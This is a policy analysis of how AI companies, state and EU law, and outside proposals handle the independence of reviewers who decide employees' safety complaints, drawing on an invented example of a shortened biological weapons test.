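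An employee can also ask for a temporary order that might put her back in her job while the case continues. The judge must grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the judge can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

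The fines are much weaker. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum penalty for breaking California's whistleblower protections at $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about eleven minutes. The $1 million penalty for breaking a safety framework does not apply to a badly run complaint channel.

California law may also protect some honest reviewers. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees who report lawbreaking to a superior, even when reporting it is part of their job. A company therefore probably could not lawfully dismiss a compliance officer for telling the chief executive that it had broken its own safety framework. This protection helps a reviewer only when she finds against the company, so it does not stop her from closing a case to avoid trouble.

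### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. Legislators in other states have already borrowed the law's complaint channel.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal process with monthly updates. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, repeated California's exception for accused officers and directors almost word for word.

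From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their safety frameworks. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. So the legislators had a workable rule on financial conflicts of interest, but the earlier bill's version of the whistleblower provisions has no similar rule for the people who handle complaints.

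Employees could not meet the auditors' standard, since they receive salaries from the company and usually own shares in it. But Illinois could have required that nobody decide a complaint about their own work. The annual audit may not fill this gap, because it covers compliance with the rules on frameworks and public reports, and the rules on whistleblowers are in a separate section. An auditor could find that the company had cut a safety test short without looking at how it had treated the person who reported it.

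Connecticut's ban on retaliation has applied since 1 October 2026, and large developers must have an anonymous channel by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The company must update the reporter every month and its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the reporter has accused. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1,000 per violation, a tenth of California's maximum.

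Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that Connecticut's law imposes a duty to investigate reports and take immediate action to eliminate dangers, but Davis Wright Tremaine did not mention this duty in a longer account written before the governor signed the bill. A duty to eliminate dangers would be a real advance on California's law, which requires the company to report what it did but does not expressly require it to do anything. Neither firm described a rule about who should carry out the investigation.

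New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires no internal channel. Davis Wright Tremaine found in July 2026 that it "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely", and Morrison Foerster (2026) also found no protections comparable to California's. METR's guide treats the act as mostly the same as SB 53, which seems fair for its safety duties but not for complaints.

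New York's general whistleblower law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A danger to one person can be enough, whereas SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk. But employees normally have to try to tell their employer before they go to a public authority, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Some employees must therefore go to a company's internal reviewers first, and New York sets no standard for those reviewers.

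### The EU Whistleblower Directive

European law comes closer to regulating the person who judges a complaint. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) requires private companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel. It sets minimum standards, which each member state turns into national law.

Article 9 of the Directive requires the company to designate "an impartial person or department" to follow up reports. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy evidently follows this wording when it calls Compliance the "impartial function". The Directive defines follow-up as assessing whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. The impartiality requirement therefore applies to whoever decides whether a complaint is right, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

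The company still chooses the person, who may also receive the reports, and Article 9 does not regulate their pay or protect them from dismissal. The company can also hire an outside firm to run the channel under the same rules, but it selects and pays that firm.

Recital 56, in the Directive's introduction, goes a little further and calls for the role to ensure "independence and absence of conflict of interest". A recital helps courts to interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. The same recital suggests that in smaller organisations the role could go to a compliance, human resources, legal or finance chief who reports directly to the head of the organisation. The drafters apparently wanted someone senior enough to resist pressure from the people named in a complaint, but they did not ask for someone outside management's control.

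The EU Directive uses stronger words for the channels that public authorities run, which Article 11 requires to be "independent and autonomous". Even there, its test of independence is mostly about keeping reports complete, confidential, safely stored and away from unauthorised staff, rather than about appointments and terms of office, which are part of the test in *Findlay*.

National law can be stricter. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 requires the people who run an internal channel to be independent in that work. They may have other jobs in the company, but the employer must ensure that those jobs don't cause conflicts of interest. Under that rule, it would be hard to defend letting the officer in the invented example handle a complaint, at least one about a launch he had approved.

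In Europe, the company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to tell the person who reported what it has done or plans to do, and why. A person who reports in California is entitled only to updates on the investigation and any action taken, but receives them sooner. Neither timetable was designed for complaints about a launch that is a week away.

An employee in the EU can also report to a public authority without first reporting to the company, which limits the damage a poor internal channel can do. The authority investigates the alleged breach, not the company's handling of the complaint, so this isn't quite equivalent to the second hearing that made up for the planning inspector's lack of independence in *Bryan*.

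The Directive's protection against retaliation is at least as strong as California's. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had a justified reason.

### Article 87 of the AI Act and the Code of Practice

Until recently, the Directive covered an AI safety complaint only if the complaint also concerned a subject on its list, such as product safety or data protection. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the AI Act and to the people who make them. It has applied since 2 August 2026, when the European AI Office could also begin to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

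Those rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If the engineer worked in a Paris office and the company offered the model in Europe, a shortened biological weapons test could well be an infringement. She could report it to the company's impartial person with the Directive's protection against retaliation.

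Article 87 adds no new standard for that person, so the company is as free as before to choose them. The article also offers less protection to staff outside the EU. METR advises that employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection, but many of the people who test these models work in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Directive no longer applies.

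The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed the Code, so it must show in some other adequate way that it complies with the Act.

The chapter's rules on internal governance cover what staff gain or lose by giving an honest opinion about risk, which the Directive does not address. According to METR's summary, signatories promise to give the people responsible for overseeing risk enough money, staff, computing power and information, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, maintaining channels for concerns, and keeping risk staff independent, with incentives to estimate risk correctly.

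An employee on a testing team has less reason to stop a test early if her bonus does not depend on the launch date. The engineer might never have had to complain if her employer took the Code seriously. But these are examples of a good culture, so it is not clear that a signatory has to adopt each of them. They also describe independence only for the people who assess a model's risks. The people who judge complaints about those assessments may work in another department.

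Signatories also commit to telling their workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year. A worker who has read the policy knows where a complaint would go, and may decide on that basis to complain elsewhere.

### Audit committees at listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law, is the only one of these laws that requires an independent body at the top of a company's complaint procedure. Congress passed it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed.

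In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company's accounts might not survive scrutiny. She advised him not to give the matter to Vinson & Elkins, one of Enron's regular law firms, because it had worked on some of the deals. Lay used the firm anyway. Its lawyers did not examine the accounting in depth, and in October they advised that Enron did not need a wider investigation. Enron was bankrupt by December. A committee of Enron's board later concluded that the limits on the review had largely determined the review's findings.

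Section 301 of the Act requires a listed company's audit committee, a group of directors, to set up procedures for "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints" about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The procedures must let employees raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Every committee member must be independent, meaning they may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Under these rules, a committee that received Watkins's warning could have hired a firm that had no part in the deals, and Lay could not have refused to fund it.

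A newly listed company has up to a year before every member of its audit committee must be independent, so some members may not be independent when the first complaints arrive. This matters to AI developers that go public, as Anthropic already has and OpenAI is preparing to do.

The main limit is that the audit committee has to run a channel only for complaints about accounting matters, and a biological weapons test that stops on the fourth day is not one. It might become a matter for investors if the company's filings described the test as complete, and another part of the Act protects employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, including when they report it internally. But the audit committee's duty does not extend that far. An engineer at a listed AI company could therefore have a right to use an independent committee's procedure to complain about how the company recorded the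 cost of the test, but not to complain that the company never finished it.

Section 301 also has limits. The committee must establish complaint procedures but doesn't have to decide each case, so it can leave most of the work to the compliance or legal department. Its members can also own shares in the company, and companies commonly pay directors partly in shares.

An AI company could extend its audit committee's complaint procedure to safety complaints without waiting for a new law. The committee's members would need technical advice, because directors who can read a balance sheet may not be able to judge whether, say, four days of testing was enough. They already have the power to hire experts, which most bodies that now hear safety complaints lack.

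### Who decides the complaint?

Lawmakers have regulated how companies receive complaints fairly closely, and they have also regulated retaliation, but companies have far more freedom in how they investigate and decide complaints. California, Illinois, Connecticut and the EU all require channels that protect the reporter's identity, and each has rules on what the company must tell the reporter afterwards. In California and the EU, an employer accused of retaliation has to justify its actions. But under SB 53, one executive could sort a complaint, investigate it and reject it, and the employee could challenge the process only by arguing that it was not "reasonable".

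There are reasonable grounds for this. Companies differ in size and structure, so a rule that suited Google could be unworkable at a developer with a few hundred staff. Courts are also more used to deciding why an employer dismissed someone than whether a compliance officer was independent enough. And an employee who distrusts the internal channel can go to a public authority in all of these places, although in New York she may have to try the company first.

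But an authority may act too late for a launch that is days away, so the internal reviewer's decision may be the only one that affects it. A single sentence barring people from deciding complaints about their own decisions would have helped, and it would suit companies of any size. Germany's rule on conflicts of interest is not much longer.

The table compares these laws with the eight-point checklist. Illinois and Connecticut broadly follow California. The table omits the RAISE Act, which addresses none of the eight points.

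| Point | SB 53 (California) | Whistleblower Directive, with Article 87 (EU) | Code of Practice (EU) | Sarbanes-Oxley section 301 (accounting only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | No rule | Company must choose someone impartial | No rule for complaint reviewers | Committee of independent directors |
| Removal | No direct rule, though a reviewer who reports lawbreaking may have protection | No rule in Article 9 | No rule | No rule, but executives cannot simply dismiss a director |
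| Pay and equity | No rule | No rule | Sound incentives for risk staff, as an example | No consulting or advisory fees; shares allowed |
| Reporting line | Quarterly reports to officers and directors, except anyone accused | A recital favours independence | Independence for risk staff, as an example | The committee is part of the board |
| Access to evidence | No rule | Reviewer can ask the reporter for more information | Enough information for those who oversee risk | Committee can hire lawyers and advisers at the company's expense |
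| Power to decide | No rule | Duty to follow up, but no power to overrule management | No rule | Committee sets the procedure |
| Publication | Monthly updates to the reporter | Feedback with grounds, within three months of acknowledgement | Yearly notice of the whistleblower policy to staff | No rule |
| Appeal | None inside the company | None inside the company | No rule | No rule |

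## What independence have experts and campaigners proposed for internal bodies?

Companies are largely free under the law to choose who decides a complaint, so the most detailed ideas about independence have come from an anti-corruption group, a standards body, researchers and campaigners. The proposals below all keep the review body inside the company. They broadly agree that reviewers should be impartial, but differ on how a company should have to show this.

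### Standards for any organisation

In 2022, the anti-corruption group Transparency International published 20 principles for internal whistleblowing systems. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022) recommends that an organisation put an impartial person or department in charge of the system, free from conflicts of interest and with "sufficient independence, powers and resources". This goes further than Article 9 of the EU Directive, which requires impartiality but does not require powers or resources. However, "sufficient" is vague enough that a company could decide its present arrangements already qualify.

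The reason for the principle is that people who don't trust an internal system stay silent or go straight to the authorities or the public, as Transparency International points out. The organisation then loses the chance to fix the problem itself.

Another principle is that whistleblowers should have meaningful opportunities to contribute while the organisation follows up their report. This would help the engineer in the invented example more directly, because she could correct an investigator who was trying to answer the wrong question.

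The principles also make an organisation's top leaders accountable for the system. That is sensible for most complaints, because a hotline will not achieve much if the chief executive ignores it. But the most serious complaints are about those leaders, and the system is supposed to be independent of them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary standards for industry, published its guidelines *Whistleblowing management systems* in 2021. They are based on trust, impartiality and protection. They define an investigation as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for establishing facts, but also allow an organisation to conduct the investigation itself. An employee can therefore count as independent, though the definition includes no test for when one does.

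ISO's definition of wrongdoing may matter more to AI companies. It covers any act or omission that can cause harm, including a risk to public safety, even if no one has broken a rule. Under this definition, an engineer who thinks a lawful launch is too dangerous is reporting possible wrongdoing, and the company should assess her report as carefully as any other, regardless of its label. OpenAI's separate, lighter review of safety concerns does not fit this approach.

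### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has tried to measure independence. It scores companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It based most of the criteria on ISO's guidelines, the EU Directive and guidance from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added several about AI safety.

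Three of the points directly concern independence. A company should have a "provably independent" person or department to receive and handle reports, ideally attached to the board. Its investigators should be independent of the departments they investigate and have enough AI expertise and resources to do the job. Employees should have a formal right to appeal to an independent body or a board committee.

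"Provably" is the most important word in the scheme because it means the company must produce evidence. In *Zapata*, the Delaware Supreme Court similarly made the company prove that its committee was independent.

The Future of Life Institute published one set of scores in November 2025. These are out of date because Anthropic published its noncompliance policy the following month and OpenAI replaced its policy in January 2026. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer scores, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the November score followed by the newer one.

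| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.7, then 5.7 | 4.8, then 5.4 | 4.9, then 5.6 |
| Investigation process, average of the five points below | 1, then 3 | 2, then 6 | 3, then 5 |
| Independent recipient | 4, then 5 | 6, then 3 | 6, then 8 |
| Independent and expert investigators | 0, then 10 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 10 |
| Right of appeal | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 5 |
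| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 2, then 2 |

Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, OpenAI scored highest for its investigation process but lowest on the three points about independence. Its score for the process tripled only because its score for deadlines improved, while its average on independence fell from 3.7 to 2.7. Anthropic's average on those three points rose from 1.3 to 5, and Google's from 3.7 to 7.7.

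The overall score is the average of five categories, only one of which is investigation, so a company could score 8 out of 10 with no fair way of deciding a complaint.

Google's high scores need caution for a different reason, because the company has not published a full policy. The institute relied partly on Google's survey answers, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three. The two assessments may have been based on different documents, but nobody outside Google can determine which is more accurate.

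Some of the individual scores are also hard to explain. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its Integrity Line lets Compliance exchange messages with people who have not given their names. It received full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, even though AIWI could not find one in the policy. Anthropic's 10 for independent investigators looks generous because the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves the release of models, receives reports by default. The scores help identify gaps, but a difference of a point or two between companies means very little.

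No company scored any points for having an outsider regularly audit and certify its system, or for monitoring retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. OpenAI follows up after 30 to 45 days, which would miss retaliation by a manager who waited until the next annual review.

### What the companies told the institute

The survey asked how independently the companies' whistleblowing teams can investigate. Three companies answered, and all chose the strongest option. They said their teams could open investigations on their own initiative, including into senior management, and bring in outside experts without approval.

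Another question was how these teams get the technical expertise they need. All three companies said their teams could consult the company's own AI experts in confidence, and one said it also had AI experts on the team. None of the three selected the option of a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval.

The companies may have filled in the form quickly, but if both sets of answers are accurate, the teams are free to hire an outside expert but have no money set aside to pay one. In the invented example, an investigator who wanted a biologist to judge whether four days of testing was enough might have to ask for funds from the managers who stopped the test. Audit committees that handle accounting complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act do not have to ask managers for this money.

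### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessments

AIWI made 13 recommendations about OpenAI's 2024 policy. In January 2026, it found that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had shared its findings with OpenAI's leaders, but the company said it was already rewriting the policy when it received them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the campaign.

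AIWI measured the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU Directive. Its outside reviewers included an employment lawyer, a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation, and Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the group that wrote ISO's guidelines. The reviewers are knowledgeable, but most of them support or represent whistleblowers, and a corporate compliance chief might have weighed the policy differently. AIWI's findings overlap with the Future of Life Institute's scores, but AIWI helped the institute research whistleblowing policies and used the institute's data in its own review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

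In January AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was, whether an employee could appeal or whether anyone monitored how well the system worked. It also pointed out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out using attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential discussions with lawyers, to withhold discussions about a report. If company lawyers helped to handle the engineer's complaint, and she then lost her job and sued, OpenAI might be able to keep some of the best evidence about its motives out of court.

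AIWI promised fuller evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and planned to use Transparency International's assessment framework for them. The framework contains 130 questions about an organisation's system, according to Transparency International's *A framework for optimal whistleblower protection*. Neither evaluation is known to have appeared by early December 2026. AIWI has published only its first thoughts on Anthropic, in which it praised the company for committing to monitor its own system but did not judge whether the RSO should be the main recipient of reports.

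AIWI also asks companies to publish what guarantees their reviewers' independence, how appeals work, and the results of complaints. Ideally, an outsider would audit the system regularly. Publishing results should be manageable, since a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that slightly more than half published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Publishing a better procedure would not persuade everyone to use it. In AIWI's interviews, many current and former AI company insiders did not know or understand their employer's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took training on how to report a concern. If that is true, an employee could attract suspicion before making a complaint to an independent reviewer.

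Campaigners have not fully defined independence. *Call on AI Companies*, a post about AIWI's campaign, calls for more detail in the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act on what the independence of an internal system should look like. The request is reasonable, but Congress is more likely to adopt a definition if someone proposes one.

### Internal auditors

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a more specific proposal in a 2023 paper, *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function*. Banks and other large companies often divide risk management between three groups. The teams that run the business handle the risks they create. Risk and compliance staff set limits and check on those teams. Internal auditors examine whether the other two groups are doing their jobs properly, and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

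Schuett argued that AI developers need internal auditors, who could find weaknesses in how a company manages risk and give directors a more accurate picture than executives might. The auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

This would improve on a compliance team that answers to management. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, expects a company's board to be involved in appointing, paying and removing the head of internal audit. That would make it harder for an executive who disliked a finding to remove the person who made it. In the invented example, the auditor could take the engineer's report to the audit committee without going through the safety officer.

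Internal auditors would still be employees, and many would probably own shares. They would also need help from AI specialists, because an auditor trained to examine purchasing records may not know what a biological weapons test would have covered in its last six days.

Internal auditors are supposed to check whether a company's complaint system works, and they could not do that fairly if they ran it. It would be better for them to receive complaints about senior executives, pass these to the board, and leave the decisions to someone else. The auditors could then examine a sample of closed complaints each year to see whether the company had dismissed any too easily.

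Developers have been slow to take up the idea. The *AI Safety Index* found that Google DeepMind had neither an internal nor an external audit mechanism for frontier safety and that xAI had no audit or oversight body, and it urged Meta to establish audits of its safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic do not name internal auditors among the people who receive safety complaints. The EU's Code of Practice has adopted part of the proposal, giving a head of internal audit as an example of someone who could assure a developer's board that its risk management processes are adequate. This is close to Schuett's main purpose, but the Code does not have the auditor receive complaints.

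Going public may lead more AI developers to set up internal audit teams than the paper did. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, although newly listed companies get a year to comply. A developer listed there would already have the team and would only need to extend its work from finance to safety.

### Ethics boards

In another 2023 paper, *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier considered a separate board that would advise an AI company or oversee some of its decisions. Among other jobs, the board might serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. They set out choices about its members, legal form, resources and powers, including whether its decisions should bind the company.

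The main advantage of an ethics board over internal audit is that it could include people who neither work for the company nor own shares in it. Such boards have a discouraging record. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after protests about some of its members. In 2022, most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones against the board's advice.

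The Axon members were independent enough to object to the plan but had no power to stop it. If an employee had brought them a complaint, they would have listened sympathetically but could have done little except resign. Resigning puts pressure on a company, but it also removes the people willing to listen.

No major AI developer is publicly known to have an ethics board that hears complaints. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the nearest equivalent. Unlike Axon's board, it can stop a launch, but it can end up reviewing its own decisions. An ethics board that stayed out of approvals would avoid this problem but would need another way to get timely information about them.

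### Could complaint reviewers meet Anthropic's conflict rules?

Anthropic has written a stricter test of independence than any of these proposals, but it applies to the outside experts who review the company's Risk Reports rather than to members of an internal body. These experts must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve them.

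If Anthropic applied the same rules to everyone who decides safety complaints, neither the RSO nor any executive who owned shares could hear them. Paying a reviewer only in cash would not be enough, because the rule against financial interests also covers everyone above the reviewer in the reporting chain. An employee who ultimately answered to the chief executive would be disqualified if the chief executive held shares. A salary from Anthropic might itself count as a financial interest.

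Anthropic could come close to independent review by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) appoint a reviewer who is paid a fixed fee and reports to the trustees. An engineer's complaint about a launch would then go to someone who has no stake in the company's share price and whose boss didn't approve the launch. The reviewer would also need guaranteed access to test logs.

OpenAI would find this harder to copy because a reviewer who reported to the OpenAI Foundation would still answer to an organisation that loses money when the company's value falls. OpenAI could bar the reviewer from holding shares or receiving bonuses tied to launches, but it could not easily satisfy a rule that covers the whole reporting chain.

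Even strict rules can miss important conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside organisations that test AI models. He argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his satirical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job, and he worries that the company won't invite him to evaluate its models again if his report is critical.

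Complaint reviewers face the same problem, though the example is a caricature and Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic of the forum. A reviewer with no shares may hope to join the company next year, or fear that the trustees will choose somebody more agreeable when the contract ends. A ban on current financial interests might not cover either case. An AI company could adopt a shorter version of the United Nations' rules for its judges, perhaps a single three-year term followed by a two-year ban on working for the company.

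A rule against every past connection would exclude too many people, since most experts on testing AI models have worked for or advised a developer, or have friends who do. Bak-Coleman also objects that the forum's standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar control by one. Complaint reviewers could have the same conflict, since an expert with shares in a rival might gain from delaying a launch and so be too ready to uphold a complaint. It seems better to ban current interests in any AI developer, require disclosure of older ties and let the employee object to a particular reviewer.

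### Cost, expertise and managers' authority

Cost is the weakest objection to these proposals, at least for the largest developers. Suppose four full-time reviewers and a budget for outside experts cost $4 million a year. That would be 0.8 per cent of annual revenue for a company at $500 million, the threshold for California's internal channel, and 0.04 per cent for a company at $10 billion. Smaller developers could find the expense harder to justify. Transparency International suggests that private organisations with fewer than 250 employees could share the staff who receive and investigate reports, although each would remain responsible for confidentiality and for fixing what went wrong.

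Sharing reviewers would be awkward for rival AI companies because the reviewers would see each company's secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That argument does not apply to an independent reviewer who works inside one company and keeps its information there. A company worried about leaks has a good reason to give employees an internal reviewer they trust.

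Expertise is a more serious problem, because the people who best understand a test are often those who designed it or approved its results. A reviewer who knows nothing about biology could easily accept a bad explanation from them. But a reviewer can question them as witnesses without letting them decide the case. A large AI company should usually be able to find qualified reviewers who did not work on the disputed decision, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. If it has only three or four experts in a speciality, it would probably have to hire a reviewer from outside.

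The hardest objection to letting a reviewer overturn any launch decision is that deciding when a model is ready is a manager's job. Such a reviewer would in effect be running launches without being responsible for the product. The *AI Safety Index* recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That might make launches safer, but it would not give employees an independent hearing, because the group would be making the decisions that employees complain about.

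This objection is strongest when an employee thinks a model is too dangerous and managers have considered the same evidence and disagree. It is much weaker when the complaint is about a broken rule, because checking whether a ten-day test ran for ten days does not take away anyone's right to run the business. Managers could still choose the remedy, as long as they gave the board written reasons whenever they rejected a reviewer's finding. Similarly, a manager's authority to dismiss people is no reason to let that manager decide whether a dismissal was retaliation.

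Some campaigners think internal reform will not be enough. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah after OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, argues that a company under voluntary self-policing shares only what it wants and hides the rest. Yet AIWI, which Koch helps to lead, still spends much of its time trying to improve companies' internal policies. The two positions are compatible because even a good internal reviewer can make a mistake, and an employee may then need somewhere else to go.

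## Which outside adjudicators and regulator-appointed panels have been suggested?

An employee who loses before an internal reviewer may want someone outside the company to review the case. That could be a law firm the company hires, a permanent body it funds but does not control, or an expert sent by a regulator. More independent reviewers tend to know less about the company's models and take longer to get the evidence.

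The table starts with the options closest to the company.

| Option | Who appoints | Who pays | What it can see | What it can order | Status in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigator | The company, for one case | The company | What the company hands over | Nothing | OpenAI has used one |
| External ombudsman | The company, or several companies together | The company or its industry | What employees and the company share | Usually nothing | The "Right to Warn" letter asked for something similar |
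| Standing adjudicator | Trustees, after the company picks the first members | The company, through a trust | What the company has agreed to show | What the company has agreed to obey | Borrowed from social media |
| Embedded assessors | The company, by agreement with an outside organisation | No fixed rule | Much of what comparable staff see | Nothing | Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted them |
| Public authority or court | The state | Mostly taxpayers | What the law lets it demand | Fines, reinstatement or, in the EU, limits on a model | Exists in the EU and California; a federal bill would add a route for retaliation |
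| Regulator-appointed reviewer | The regulator appoints or approves | Usually the company | What the review reasonably needs | Nothing, but the regulator can act on the report | Borrowed from finance; the EU has a related power |

### Outside investigators

OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's removal, and a company could also hire outside lawyers to review an employee's complaint. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, suggests involving lawyers when someone alleges lawbreaking, especially if the company is considering action against that person. Outside lawyers can add "a level of independence" and may also strengthen the company's claim to legal privilege.

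Those two benefits conflict for the employee. A firm could conclude that the engineer in the invented example was right, and privilege might keep her from finding out. A company that wants its staff to trust the investigation should agree at the start to send the complainant written findings.

The Debevoise guide also recommends that investigators who know a whistleblower's identity keep it to themselves, and that the team have AI expertise or consultants who can supply it. If the company followed this advice, she could explain the test to an outside lawyer without her manager learning that she had complained.

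The investigator still depends on the client for work. In 2014 the consultancy PwC paid $25 million to settle a case in which New York's financial regulator found that PwC had softened a report on a Japanese bank's dealings with sanctioned countries after the bank pressed for changes. The report went to regulators who expected an objective account.

A law firm that investigates a company can lose much more future income by criticizing it than it earns from the investigation. Suppose a firm is paid $3 million for an investigation and hopes to win another $20 million of work from the same company. If a critical report would cut its chance of getting that work from 50 to 20 per cent, the report would cost the firm an expected $6 million, twice its fee. A company can remove most of the temptation to soften the report by choosing a firm that does no other work for it and promising not to hire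 that firm again for several years.

### External ombudsmen and advisers

An ombudsman receives complaints outside the chain of management and can investigate and make recommendations, but usually cannot order anything. Some German companies appoint outside lawyers to the role. An employee can tell the lawyer everything, and the lawyer passes on the complaint without naming the employee.

Volkswagen introduced outside ombudsmen in 2006, but its engineers kept fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests until American regulators exposed the practice in 2015. An ombudsman can act only on what people report, and people may not report a problem even when they can do so confidentially.

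The "appropriate independent organization" in the "Right to Warn" letter would be fairly close to an external ombudsman. Even if it couldn't issue orders, it would have some influence if it could warn the public without giving details, as William Saunders suggested. But a company could reasonably complain that it had no way to answer such an accusation.

Several AI developers could share one ombudsman. It would have enough cases to keep its staff busy, and no single company could threaten most of its income. Financial firms in the UK share the Financial Ombudsman Service in this way and fund it through levies and case fees. Despite its name, the service also adjudicates, because its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. An AI ombudsman would need a law, or a contract signed by all the developers, to have the same power.

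AIWI offers a much more limited advisory service called Third Opinion, through which insiders can anonymously consult independent experts whom they and AIWI choose together. It is for questions that don't reveal confidential information. The engineer could ask in general terms whether the last days of a long biological test tend to matter, and a good answer might help her decide whether her complaint was strong enough to make. But the expert could not obtain the logs or hear the safety officer's side, and the company would not have to act.

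### A trust-funded adjudicator on the model of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to create an outside body that can overrule it. The board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and took its first cases in 2020.

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, and in 2022 it committed another $150 million. Trustees pay the board's members from this money, so a Meta executive cannot cut a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. Meta chose the first trustees and the board's first four co-chairs, and the co-chairs helped it choose the other early members. Members serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for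 how they decide cases.

Meta's Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The board's wider recommendations are only advice, although Meta has to respond to them. An AI developer could divide its adjudicator's powers in the same way. The adjudicator could order the company to finish a test that its own framework requires, but could only advise it to write a better one.

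The Oversight Board's weakest point is its access to evidence. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven and only partly answered two others. Later that year, the board said the company had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. This would be a more serious problem in AI, because only the company has the test logs, whereas anyone can look at a disputed post. An AI developer would have to promise access to logs, systems and staff before the first complaint arrived.

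Meta can also change the rules the board applies. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech and began ending its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily. AI developers can rewrite their frameworks too. If a developer does so after the engineer complains, the adjudicator should apply the rule in force when the managers stopped the test.

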